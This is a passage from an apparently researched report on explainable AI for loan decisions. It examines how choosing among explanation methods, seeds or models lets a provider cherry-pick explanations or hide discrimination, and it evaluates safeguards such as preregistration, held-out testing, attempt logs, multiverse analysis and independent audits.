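The model that scores the explanations takes as input the attributions and measures of their faithfulness and stability. People rate whole explanations and can also mark individual features whose attributions look wrong. The system uses these marks to create extra training examples. If people rated an explanation as good but marked one feature as wrong, slightly changing that feature's attribution should not change the rating.

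To test this with real users, Stradiotti and colleagues explained 1,050 predictions of whether a football shot would result in a goal. Five people rated each explanation. After the researchers removed explanations on which the raters disagreed too much, their method scored a good explanation higher than a bad one with a probability of 0.64. The best competing method reached 0.53. Using the model's confidence in its prediction as the score got only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a good explanation.

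The raters knew football but not the model, so their ratings mainly reflect how plausible the explanations seemed. A bank that trained such a system only on its loan officers' opinions could withhold the explanations that reveal a problem, such as heavy reliance on postcode. The faithfulness and stability labels that Stradiotti and colleagues used in their other tests reduce this risk.

A stricter threshold means fewer but better explanations, provided the scores separate good ones from bad ones well. Suppose 20% of the bank's explanations are bad, and the scores of good and bad explanations follow bell curves of equal width. The share of bad explanations among those the bank still sends would be:

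| Explanations withheld | Separation of 0.64 | Separation of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 25% | 16% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% | 2.5% |

If its separation matched the football study's, the bank could withhold half its explanations and 14% of the rest would still be bad. With a separation of 0.90, which the system reached on one dataset with simulated ratings, withholding a quarter of the explanations would remove about three quarters of the bad ones. The bank should therefore measure the separation on its own cases before paying for the extra reviews.

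Abstaining shows that the explanation failed but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The employee who takes over has to make a new decision and give the reasons for it. If the employee only writes a convincing reason for the model's refusal, the applicant gets another post hoc explanation, this time one that hasn't been tested for faithfulness.

### Showing several explanations

The bank could also show the conflicting explanations and let people judge, which makes most sense when those people are analysts. Laberge and colleagues recommend showing partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side when the data are not split into groups, because a gap between them reveals an interaction. *Why do explanations fail?* cites a 2021 study by Okeson and colleagues that used disagreement as a starting point for auditing a model.

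The evidence on other users is mixed. *Why do explanations fail?* reports that in several user studies, disagreement between explanations confused people and led them to trust the system less, reject it or choose an explanation for questionable reasons. It also cites research in which people formed an opinion from the first information they saw and early signs of a system's weaknesses strongly affected their trust. The order in which the bank shows the explanations could therefore influence which one people believe.

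The same review cites a 2022 study by Bove and colleagues in which combining counterfactual explanations with feature attributions helped people understand a model. These two kinds of explanation answer different questions, so the result is better evidence for showing complementary explanations than contradictory ones.

A loss of trust can be appropriate, because people should trust an unreliable explanation less. Researchers would have to measure whether showing the conflict improves people's decisions, such as by helping them detect a faulty model more often. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, many participants who saw two conflicting explanations chose between them by habit or intuition. Showing both is therefore unlikely to be enough unless people also learn why the explanations differ.

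An applicant has less use for a contradiction than an analyst does. A letter stating that debt both raised and lowered the risk would give the applicant nothing to act on. But the letter could truthfully state that debt raised the risk compared with approved applicants, and separately give the risk the model would have estimated if the debt had been 1,000 euros lower.

### What the bank can put in the letter

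Suppose SHAP and the one-at-a-time method both list debt and credit history but give different third reasons, and neither set of three closes 80% of the gap to approved applicants. The bank can still write that debt and credit history raised the estimated risk, because both methods support this. It should not call them the main reasons, because changing them would leave too much of the gap open.

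This weaker sentence may not satisfy a law that requires a lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal, as Regulation B does in the United States. If the bank cannot state them, an employee should decide the application again without relying on the model's output. If many applications end this way, it would be worth testing whether an interpretable model is accurate enough to replace the current one.

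## How does searching through methods produce a preferred story?

The bank allowed three attempts at explaining each refusal and fixed their order in advance. Without such a limit, an analyst could keep trying methods until one gave an acceptable result. Selecting explanations by their score can let poor methods pass by luck, while selecting them by their content can lead the analyst to whatever reason they hoped to find.

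### Passing the threshold by luck

Suppose the bank requires a consistency score of at least 0.75 and has five methods with a true consistency of 0.70. All five should fail. But the bank measures each method on a limited number of cases, so the measured scores vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold is one standard deviation above the true value, and if the errors follow a bell curve, each method passes by luck 16% of the time. If one method passes with probability *p* and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *m* methods passes is

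$$1-(1-p)^m$$

For five methods, this is 58%. The highest of the five scores averages 0.76, so a bank that recorded only the best score would usually record a pass.

Retesting the winning method on new cases would catch most of these lucky passes, because the method would fail the retest 84% of the time. Using four times as many cases in the original test would also help. It would reduce the standard deviation to 0.025 and the probability that at least one of the five methods passes to 11%.

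### Finding the wanted explanation

Suppose instead that the loan model relies heavily on postcode, and the bank would prefer a letter that doesn't mention it. Each method has a 0.2 probability of leaving postcode out of its top three features. If the methods are independent, the probability that at least one of six leaves it out is 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74.

| Methods tried | At least one passes by luck | At least one leaves out postcode |
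|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 49% |
| 5 | 58% | 67% |
| 6 | 65% | 74% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% |

Correlation between the methods lowers these figures. If all six methods always gave the same explanation, trying them all would leave the probability at 20%. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found that two pairs agreed closely. If each of these pairs always gave the same answer, the six methods would count as four, and the probability would be 59%.

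Something unusual about an applicant could also affect every method at once. Suppose all six methods share a single outcome half of the time and are independent otherwise, so that the correlation between any two is 0.5. The probability that at least one method gives the preferred explanation is 0.20 when they share an outcome and 0.74 when they are independent, which makes it 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.47 overall. An analyst who wants a particular explanation is therefore most likely to find it by using methods that tend to disagree.

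Rerunning the chosen explanation does not reveal this kind of selection. With a given set of background applicants, exact SHAP leaves out postcode either every time or never, so the chosen explanation can be perfectly stable across reruns. An acceptance threshold helps only partly. If 60% of explanations pass it, regardless of whether they mention postcode, the probability that at least one of six passes and leaves out postcode is still 54%.

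The search also makes the result less informative. Suppose a method leaves out postcode in 20% of cases when the model relies on it and in 90% when it does not, and an outsider thinks the model is equally likely to rely on postcode or not. If the bank always uses the same method, a letter that omits postcode raises the probability that the model doesn't rely on it from 50% to 82%. If the bank picked the most convenient of six independent explanations, the probability rises only to 58%, because the bank could probably have found one that omits postcode even if the model relied on it. The letter looks the same either way, so the outsider cannot tell which probability applies.

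### P-hacking

Scientists have studied this problem as p-hacking, which means collecting or analysing data in different ways until a result becomes statistically significant. They usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was no real effect. A researcher who planned a single test would get a false positive 5% of the time. They then allowed the researcher some common freedoms and counted how often at least one analysis was significant. The right-hand column gives a comparable choice for the bank:

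| Researcher's freedom | False positives | Comparable choice for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Using either of two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% | Using either of two measures of agreement |
| Adding ten people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Drawing more samples only if the explanation fails |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% | Comparing the applicant with everyone or with a narrower group |
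| Dropping one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% | Leaving one method out of the comparison |
| All four | 60.7% | All four |

The percentages do not apply to explanations, but the first row shows how correlation between tests lowers the false-positive rate. Three independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. The researcher's three tests did so only 9.5% of the time, because two used measures with a correlation of 0.5 and the third used the average of those measures.

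Stopping data collection once a result is significant also produces more false positives. The simulated researcher tested ten people per group, then kept adding one person to each group and retesting until the result was significant or each group had 50 people. This raised the false-positive rate to 22%. A bank that reran LIME until its explanation passed would be doing much the same.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show that searching through methods can produce even an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. According to the analysis, which adjusted for their fathers' ages, the Beatles song had made students almost a year and a half younger.

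Simmons and colleagues attribute such results to researchers wanting a significant result when it is often unclear which analysis is right, not to malice. In about 30 psychology articles, they found cut-offs for "too slow" responses ranging from 1 to 5 seconds, along with several rules based on averages or percentages. None of these is necessarily wrong, so researchers can easily justify whichever one produces a significant result. An analyst explaining an AI model has similar freedom when choosing a reference input or *k*.

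*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) lists twelve p-hacking strategies and simulates their effects. The practice may do less damage to science as a whole than these simulations suggest. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) found signs of p-hacking across many fields, but concluded that its effect was weak compared with the real effects under study and that it probably doesn't drastically change conclusions drawn from many studies combined. That doesn't help the refused applicant, who gets one letter and has no other explanations to combine it with.

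### Searching without meaning to

An analyst can have the same problem after running only one method. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis. For the bank, these would be:

- It has one method and uses it for every refusal.
- It has several methods and chooses one before it sees the data.
- It runs one method per refusal, but would have run another if the data had looked different.
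- It runs every method and reports the explanation it likes best.

Gelman and Loken think researchers commonly let the data shape a single analysis, and then hear any criticism of this as an accusation that they tried many analyses and reported the best result. Since they know they ran only one, they conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

One of their examples is a study of how Democrats' and Republicans' scores on a short maths test depend on whether its questions concern health care or the military. The researcher might find the expected pattern only among men and reason that men are more ideological. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher could have reasoned that women are more sensitive to context. Either comparison would seem to follow from the theory, so the researcher would not feel they had made a choice.

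An analyst explaining a loan refusal makes similar choices. The analyst may notice that the applicant has an unusually low income and compare them only with other people on low incomes. With a different applicant, the analyst would have chosen a different group. Each decision may be sensible, but the analyst made it after seeing the case, so the result could depend on what the analyst expected to find. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, treats decisions about preparing data the same way as decisions about analysing it. For the bank, preparing the data would include deciding whether to enter postcode as one feature or twenty.

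Gelman and Loken also quote a line of reasoning from Humphreys and colleagues, in which a researcher with several reasonable measures thinks that the one with a significant result is probably the least noisy. The researcher may be right about this, but is wrong to draw conclusions from that measure alone. An analyst choosing between explanations could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the method with the clearest explanation is the most accurate and ignoring the others.

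The problem is smaller when real differences are large and measurements are precise. If debt has by far the largest attribution under every suitable method, it doesn't matter much which one the analyst uses.

Emphasizing dishonesty can make the problem harder to notice. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), another post on the blog, warns that researchers with poor methods may think their work is fine because they are not cheating. Similarly, an honest loan officer might see no need to record which methods the bank tried.

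### Why plausible explanations have an advantage

Some of the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study chose the explanation that best fitted their intuition. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature showing that people interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at justifying conclusions they want. This matters even when an analyst has no stake in the result, because it is natural to look for mistakes in a surprising explanation and accept an expected one without checking.

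Suppose debt was the main reason for 900 of the bank's 1,000 refusals and postcode was the main reason for the other 100. Each method names one of these two reasons and is right 80% of the time. The analyst expects debt and so accepts any explanation that names it. When an explanation names postcode, the analyst runs a second, independent method and accepts its answer.

| Main reason | Refusals | Correct with one method | Correct when the analyst rechecks only postcode |
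|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 900 | 720 (80%) | 864 (96%) |
| Postcode | 100 | 80 (80%) | 64 (64%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 928 (93%) |

Rechecking only the surprising explanations raises overall accuracy from 80% to 93%, but lowers it from 80% to 64% for refusals in which the model did something unexpected. The overall gain gives the analyst good reason to think the habit works, but a bank that uses explanations to find faults in its model would miss more of them. If the bank instead ran three independent methods on every refusal and took the majority answer, accuracy would be 90% whether or not the model did something unexpected.

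Prior expectations are still useful evidence. If postcode had been the main reason for only one refusal in 1,000, most explanations that named it would be wrong, and an analyst would be right to doubt them. But the analyst's expectation is about how lending ought to work, and this particular model may work differently.

### Who benefits from the choice

Some providers have a reason to search deliberately for an explanation they prefer. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that explanations which highlight a few features give unchecked power to the decision maker who chooses those features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to use this power without changing the model or the data. The provider can switch to another explanation method,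 change the current method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it produces a suitable explanation.

The chosen explanation is still technically correct, which makes it hard to challenge. Switching methods between applicants may attract attention if one person receives a list of attributions and another a counterfactual, but changing the settings or rerunning the method leaves the format of the explanation the same.

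Goethals and colleagues group the possible motives under three aims:

- **Avoiding liability.** A company might hide discrimination, which researchers call fairwashing, or shift blame. For example, the maker of a self-driving car could choose an explanation that attributes a crash to human error instead of a design fault.
- **Promoting beliefs.** An organisation that wants stricter language requirements for immigrants could present only the explanations in which language skills predict successful integration.
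- **Making money.** A recruiter could tell applicants that knowing the programming language Python would have got them an interview, and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation.

A provider can also discriminate through the quality of its explanations, even if the model is fair. For example, a bank could tell applicants it favors to request a slightly smaller loan, and tell others to double their income. Both pieces of advice might be correct, but only the first would be easy to follow.

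Conflicting interests matter in this account. Goethals and colleagues use Bordt and colleagues' distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. Engineers debugging their own company's model want the most useful explanation, so having several to choose from helps them. But a bank and an applicant it has refused may want different things from an explanation.

The study is conceptual and assumes that providers choose deliberately, so it doesn't show how often they do. It includes one example from a dataset of Australian credit applications with fourteen features. For one refused applicant, it lists counterfactual explanations from eight algorithms. One explanation changes only the applicant's bank account, another changes only their other investments, and a third changes all fourteen features, including sex.

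Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. But four of the fourteen features, including sex, appear only in the explanation that changes every feature. That explanation would be little use in a letter, so in practice the provider has less freedom to include a feature than the example suggests.

### How often a chosen feature can be left out

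In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured this freedom on a much larger scale. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets and explained 200 predictions of each model with 12 methods, which gave 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP and Anchors. Anchors returns a rule that is enough to keep the prediction the same, such as "income below 5,000 dollars and age above 35".

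For every prediction, they calculated the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out and the share that at least one explanation includes. The averages for the two models were:

| Methods available | Features the user can leave out | Features the user can include |
|---|---|---|
| Ten counterfactual methods | 99.6% for both models | 62% and 63% |
| All 12 methods | 99.9% and 99.8% | 74% and 73% |

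On the German Credit data, a user with the ten counterfactual methods could leave out any feature but include only about 59% of them.

Counterfactuals are short, so it is easy to leave out a feature even with a single method. The algorithm that aimed for the fewest changes altered only 14% to 16% of the features on average, so its explanations left out the other 84% to 86%. Many of the omitted features may have had no influence on the prediction.

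A better test is whether a user can avoid a feature that appears in some of the counterfactuals. About 62% of features appear in at least one, but only 0.4% appear in all of them. So if one counterfactual includes a feature, the probability that at least one other omits it is roughly 99%. These figures are averages over all the datasets, so the probability could be lower on some.

The figures for including a feature need some caution too. Brughmans and colleagues counted a feature as part of a SHAP explanation if it was among the top seven, so for a model with seven features, like the bank's, SHAP would include every feature. This probably explains part of the rise from about 62% to 74%.

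The choice of counterfactual algorithm had a larger effect than the type of model on the share of features included in explanations. Algorithms designed to produce realistic examples included 58% to 59% of features across their explanations, while those that aimed only for small changes included 36% to 37%. The first group generally changed more features in each explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also notes that counterfactual methods differ most when they optimise different qualities. The share of features included ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets, and neither the number of features nor the model's accuracy explained much of this variation.

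Brughmans and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may disagree more than feature attributions do, partly because Krishna and colleagues found 100% feature agreement at *k* = 7. But the dataset in that comparison has only seven features, so any two rankings would share all seven. Feature attributions do have one advantage for someone looking for discrimination, because a full list gives a number for every feature, but this advantage is lost if the letter reports only the top three.

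These results matter for fairwashing because a true counterfactual can leave out a feature that influenced the decision. Suppose the loan model raises the estimated risk of applicants from certain postcodes. The statement "You would have been approved with 4,000 euros less debt" may be true for one of these applicants, even though they would also have been approved at a different address. An applicant told only about the debt has no reason to suspect that postcode mattered.

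The experiments show what a user could do with these 12 methods, but they don't show whether anyone has done it. They may understate how much freedom a user has, because Brughmans and colleagues did not vary the methods' settings or rerun the random methods.

### Searching through models

An analyst can also keep the explanation method fixed and search for a model that gives the wanted explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) names this practice and tests how easily it works with automated machine-learning software, which tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. Each choice can be defensible by itself, even if the analyst selected the combination for its explanation.

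They took 23 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome and trained a random forest with default settings on each as a baseline. For every dataset, they recorded the feature with the highest average SHAP value, regardless of sign. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but did not have this feature among its top three.

In the cherry-picking experiment, the software searched for accurate models for an hour without considering explanations, and the researchers examined the SHAP values afterwards. For about a third of the datasets, no model with better accuracy than the baseline moved the feature out of the top three. For a similar share, almost every such model did, so an analyst could get the wanted explanation just by searching for accuracy as usual.

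Some models also reversed the apparent direction of an effect. In a heart disease dataset, several models that were more accurate than the baseline linked greater height to less disease, while others, including the baseline, linked it to more disease or showed no relationship. An analyst could publish any of these results and truthfully report that the model was accurate.

In the directed search, the software looked for accurate models that gave the chosen feature little importance. Within an hour, it found such a model for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of these searches took less than six minutes, the fastest taking three seconds, and the search on German Credit took 55 minutes.

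Sharma and colleagues describe the directed search as about ten times faster than cherry-picking. The difference is partly due to their setup, in which cherry-picking always ran for the full hour before anyone looked at the explanations. Both approaches worked on about two thirds of the datasets, so directing the search mainly saved time.

A longer experiment covered the four most important features in each dataset, 92 in total, with up to 12 hours of searching. For most features, a search that learned from earlier results was about three times faster than one that chose models at random. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model, and Sharma and colleagues consider these features robust to X-hacking.

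The number is hard to interpret because the paper defines a defensible model by its accuracy. Some of the 20 features may have resisted the search only because the baseline's accuracy was hard to match. The search also did not necessarily succeed for the other 72, since this experiment measured how far a feature's importance fell and did not require the feature to leave the top three.

Redundant features make X-hacking easier. If savings and income carry exactly the same information, one model can use only income, another only savings and a third both, and all three can make identical predictions. An analyst can then choose how much credit income receives without losing any accuracy. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues found that credit could move between two closely related features, but less freely as the measurements became noisier.

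They also state that manipulation without a change in accuracy is impossible if all features are independent, which seems too strong. If debt and income are independent but equally good predictors, a model that uses only debt can be as accurate as one that uses only income. Neither would be as accurate as a model that uses both, so the claim is more convincing for models close to the best possible accuracy. A random forest with default settings may not be that close.

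X-hacking searches through models rather than explanation methods. All the experiments used SHAP, so they do not provide probabilities for trying several methods. The bank would have to choose the convenient model before it started lending, because a model chosen later could not explain refusals already made. The risk is greater in research, where a company might want to show that a drug is unrelated to some harm and can choose its model after seeing the results.

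Sharma and colleagues present no case of X-hacking in practice. Such a case would be hard to find, because a published analysis usually describes the model the researchers chose, not the others they tried.

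## Which safeguards limit selective searching, and how well do they work?

An applicant refused by a bank sees one explanation and can't tell how many others the bank looked at first. An outside auditor has much the same difficulty, even with the bank's code. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, a 2026 paper by James Hinns and colleagues, defines selective choice precisely and tests when an auditor could detect it.

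### A definition of cherry-picking

Let *F* be the models under consideration, *A* the explanation methods, and *x* the applicant. Running every method on every model gives the set of admissible explanations:

$$E_{F,A}(x)=\{a_f(x)\mid f\in F,\;a\in A\}$$

Each random seed of a randomized method counts as a separate method. A utility function scores every explanation, for example by how few features it changes. The explanations are ranked by score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and providing any explanation but the top one counts as cherry-picking. Motive doesn't matter, so an employee who sends the second-best explanation by mistake has also cherry-picked. The definition assumes that the utility function is sound and that nobody chose it to favor a particular explanation.

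In Hinns and colleagues' loan example, a bank refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros and has a temporary contract. Five counterfactual explanations are available:

| Explanation | What would have led to approval | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28,000 euros, male | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| B | 30,000 euros, permanent contract, age 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
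| C | 26,000 euros, permanent contract, age 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| D | 35,000 euros, male, age 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| E | 30,000 euros, male, permanent contract, age 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

The bank's rule is to report the explanation that changes the fewest features, which is A. But A reveals that gender may have affected the decision, so the bank sends C. This is cherry-picking, because C ranks third. (One passage in the paper has the bank avoid gender by choosing D, which also changes gender, apparently by mistake.)

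If an auditor objects, the bank can claim that its rule was to report the closest counterfactual. It rescales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five alternatives, and counts a change of gender or contract as 1. The distance is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for C and √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for A, which puts C first. The bank has disclosed a reasonable rule and left out the one it actually used, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance.

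C is only slightly closer than A, and that order depends on the scaling. If the bank instead scaled by the range of its whole customer base, say incomes from 0 to 200,000 euros and ages from 20 to 70, A would be closer (1.0001 against 1.0002). So a written rule to report "the closest counterfactual" would still let the bank decide between A and C by choosing the scale.

### What an auditor can detect

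Hinns and colleagues tested detection on Adult, a dataset about the incomes of American adults. They explained a random forest with DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. Its random version tries replacing single features with another person's values, then pairs of features, and so on, and stops at the first combination that changes the prediction. They imagined a provider that wants to avoid explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status.

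An auditor with full access has the model, the code, the ten random seeds and the stated utility function. When the provider claimed to have chosen the closest counterfactuals, the auditor could rerun the code for ten people and find closer ones. The auditor found nothing better for the same ten people when the provider claimed to have chosen the counterfactuals with the fewest changes, because many explanations tied. Among 100 people, eight had a better explanation the provider had passed over. If selection is detectable in 8% of cases, a random sample of ten will miss it 43% of the time, and an auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

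With partial access, some of this information is missing, such as the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran the counterfactual search method DiCE with 50 model seeds and 50 search seeds. For each seed, they ran it once with all features available and once without the sensitive ones, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the run without sensitive features changed fewer features, so a provider that hides discrimination can score better on this measure than an honest one. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, and leaving out some features may lead it to a simpler one. Distance and plausibility were no more reliable as signs of cherry-picking.

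These tests compare quality scores, but an auditor could also count how often the sensitive features appear. For at least eight of the 100 people sampled, the best explanation changed a sensitive feature. The provider's selection would contain few or no such explanations, and that gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The provider could still argue that nobody can act on advice to change their sex. That is a fair reason to leave sex out of advice, but not out of a check for discrimination.

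An auditor who sees only the explanations can prove almost nothing, because some model and method could have produced any of them honestly. The auditor can prove more if the provider has committed to a simple model. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, and two refused applicants compare their letters. One was told that a higher income would have led to approval, and the other that a lower income would have. No linear model could produce both letters, because it gives income a single weight with one sign. The applicants would know that the bank had misdescribed its procedure, but not which explanations it had withheld.

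Because detection works so poorly, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the choices beforehand:

- Software developers should let users control every random seed.
- Providers should disclose the full procedure, with the computing budget in model runs and not in seconds. They should take seeds from a list declared in advance or combine the results of several.
- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much the seeds and settings matter.
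- Regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking.

Goethals and colleagues also want agreed standards, independent auditors, and a say for the people affected in which methods become standard. Until then, they would require companies to disclose their explanation method and settings, though they accept that this would remove only some of the freedom to manipulate explanations.

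### Fixing the choices in advance

Researchers in psychology and medicine often preregister their studies, filing a dated plan before they analyse the data. *Reproducibility* (2025) explains that this lets reviewers distinguish predictions from hypotheses formed after seeing the results. It adds that AI conferences and journals do not currently require preregistration.

The bank's plan would state the measure, the threshold, the order of the methods and the maximum number of attempts. An auditor with this plan would have noticed the switch from fewest changes to shortest distance. The plan would also forbid the bank from repeatedly rerunning LIME to get a pass, or from adding a fourth method after three had failed.

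A vague preregistration plan does little to limit selective searching. Sharma and colleagues think preregistration could help against X-hacking if the plan covers all the models and settings that the software might search. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers who use AI agents as study participants can similarly vary the model, the prompt and the sampling settings until they get the result they want.

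People also find it hard to write an exact plan. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues watched six doctoral students fill in a plan and then train a model to predict depression in teenagers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to specific variables or ways of preparing the data. One student considered registering two versions of the task, which would have left open which result to report. Another planned to replace missing values with the average and later decided the most common value would be better, but kept to the plan.

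That student's decision is some of the most direct evidence that a plan can change what an analyst does. But the study had no comparison group, and the students were predicting outcomes rather than explaining a model. No published experiment appears to have tested whether preregistration, or any other safeguard against selective searching, changes the explanations that researchers report.

Some applied researchers work from a fixed plan. In *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, researchers finalised their analysis plan before fitting any models. They then calculated SHAP values on validation data and reported confidence intervals for the features' overall importance. The study shows that fixing a plan in advance is feasible, but it does not show what the researchers would have reported without one.

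The main drawback of preregistration is the time it takes. *Reproducibility* cites a 2022 study in which researchers associated the practice with more stress and longer projects, but recommended it overall.

A plan doesn't show what the bank did before writing it. The bank could try six methods, find the one whose explanations rarely include postcode, and only then register it. An industry standard would prevent this, because the bank would no longer choose its own method.

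### Confirming on new cases

The bank can choose a method using one set of past refusals and test it once on another. This mainly protects against accepting a method that passed by luck. In the earlier example of five methods that should all have failed, it would cut the chance of accepting one from 58% to about 9%. If the bank has to split its existing cases in half, the scores become noisier and the chance is about 18% instead.

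Checking an explanation method on new cases does little to guard against someone choosing the method for what its explanations include or omit. A method that leaves postcode out of the first 500 explanations will probably leave it out of the next 500 too.

The new cases also lose their value if the bank keeps reusing them. Hofman and colleagues asked their six students what they would do if a model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would follow the plan, and the other three described steps that reused the test data. The students had just spent a session working with a procedure designed to prevent this, so a written rule may not be enough. It would be safer for someone else to hold the test cases and release them once.

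### Choosing without seeing the explanations

The bank can avoid choosing a method based on the features it names by hiding those features until it has chosen. Until then, the software would show analysts only each method's scores for faithfulness and stability. Hofman and colleagues did something similar when they gave students the training data with the outcomes shuffled. The students could study each variable before planning their analysis, but could not see which ones predicted depression.

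Hiding the explanations takes little effort but doesn't prevent a method from passing by chance, so it works best when combined with new cases. It also fails if an analyst already knows which method tends to leave out postcode. And it can conceal obvious mistakes, such as an explanation that attributes most of the model's output to the application number. The bank should therefore inspect the explanations after recording its choice. If it finds an error in the data, it should correct it for every method and repeat the comparison.

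### Counting the attempts

A complete log shows how many times the bank tried to generate an explanation before it got the one it sent. The log is best kept on the server that runs the model, because every explanation method needs the model's output. Calculating exact SHAP values for one applicant on the loan model, with 100 background applicants, takes about 12,800 model runs (128 subsets of features for each background applicant). If the log shows 76,800 runs for one applicant, the bank may have made six attempts. Storing the log costs little, but it doesn't record anything the bank does with a second copy of the model.

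If the bank knows how many attempts it made, it can raise the threshold to compensate. To keep the chance of any lucky pass among the same five methods below 5%, each can have at most a 1% chance, so the threshold has to rise from 0.75 to 0.816. A good method with a true consistency of 0.80 would then pass 37% of the time instead of 84%. With more test cases, the bank would reject fewer good methods.

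*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead salmon. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. Such a correction would have fixed the error, but the paper argues that the difficulties of AI interpretability are more fundamental. It recommends treating claims about what happens inside a model as statistical claims about causes.

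For the bank, a higher threshold reduces lucky passes but doesn't prevent selection by content.

### Reporting every defensible result

Researchers can run every defensible analysis and report the range of results, which psychologists call multiverse analysis. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied this method to the fairness of a model that predicts public health-care coverage. It calculated fairness and accuracy for many combinations of design and evaluation decisions, and found that evaluation choices could give the same model vastly different fairness scores.

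Combining two methods, three comparison groups and two ways of filling in missing features gives 12 explanations for the refused loan. If postcode is among the top three features in six of them, the bank has to report that and can no longer present an explanation without postcode as the only possible one.

All 12 should explain the model that made the decision. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about borrowers in general should also vary the type of model. Thackshanaramana argues that choosing a model also means choosing an explanation, because different types of model gave such different attributions. A multiverse of only decision-tree models would therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

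Somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible. An analyst could add 12 slight variations of a setting that leaves out postcode, and postcode would then appear in a quarter of the explanations instead of half. The plan therefore has to include the list of options too.

The results are also hard to summarise. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), most researchers present them as histograms or as specification curves, charts of the results from every combination of choices. There is no agreed way to identify which decisions mattered most. Some researchers train a second model to predict the results and then examine its feature importance scores, which can mislead if that model fits poorly. Using this method to compare explanations of an AI model requires researchers to explain the second model too.

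### Checks by outsiders

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data could run an automated search over plausible models and draw a histogram of the explanations. If the published explanation is far out in the tail, the researchers who published it may have searched for it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing the code with the published description and with accepted practice in the field. They sketch both ideas without testing how well either detects X-hacking.

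A histogram would produce false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 studies involved X-hacking, and that half of these and 5% of the honest studies report an explanation in the most extreme 5% of the histogram. The reviewer would flag 25 studies with X-hacking and about 48 honest ones. The histogram would also miss X-hacking when the wanted explanation is common. On about a third of the datasets in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, almost every model that beat the baseline gave the wanted result, so that result would have been in the middle of the histogram.

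An independent rerun is more useful for detecting that the bank chose a convenient random seed. Suppose LIME leaves out postcode in one run out of five, and the bank kept such a run. An auditor who runs LIME 20 times with new seeds will find postcode in about 16 of the results. But a rerun can't reveal a choice between methods that have no randomness. Hinns and colleagues stress that a successful rerun shows only that the declared procedure could have produced the explanation, not that the bank tried nothing else.

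### Learning from the data

A common objection to fixed plans is that analysts can't anticipate everything they will learn from the data. They may discover that two features are nearly identical, or that SHAP's background sample contains people who never applied for a loan. Ignoring such discoveries to follow the plan would make the explanations worse.

A plan only has to cover the confirmation stage. During exploration, the bank can try any method on past refusals, look at the explanations and change its mind as often as it likes. It then fixes the procedure and applies it to cases it hasn't seen. An analyst looking for faults in the model may never need to leave the exploration stage, because a surprising explanation is useful as a lead even if it turns out to be wrong. It is a mistake, though, to present a result from exploration as though it had passed an independent test.

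Hofman and colleagues build this distinction into a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training, recording the question, the data and the measures of success. They complete the second after training but before testing, recording the final model, its settings, any earlier use of the test data and any changes to the plan. Readers can then judge those changes. The bank could use the first part to record the sentence in the letter, the measure and the threshold, and the second to record the methods it has chosen.

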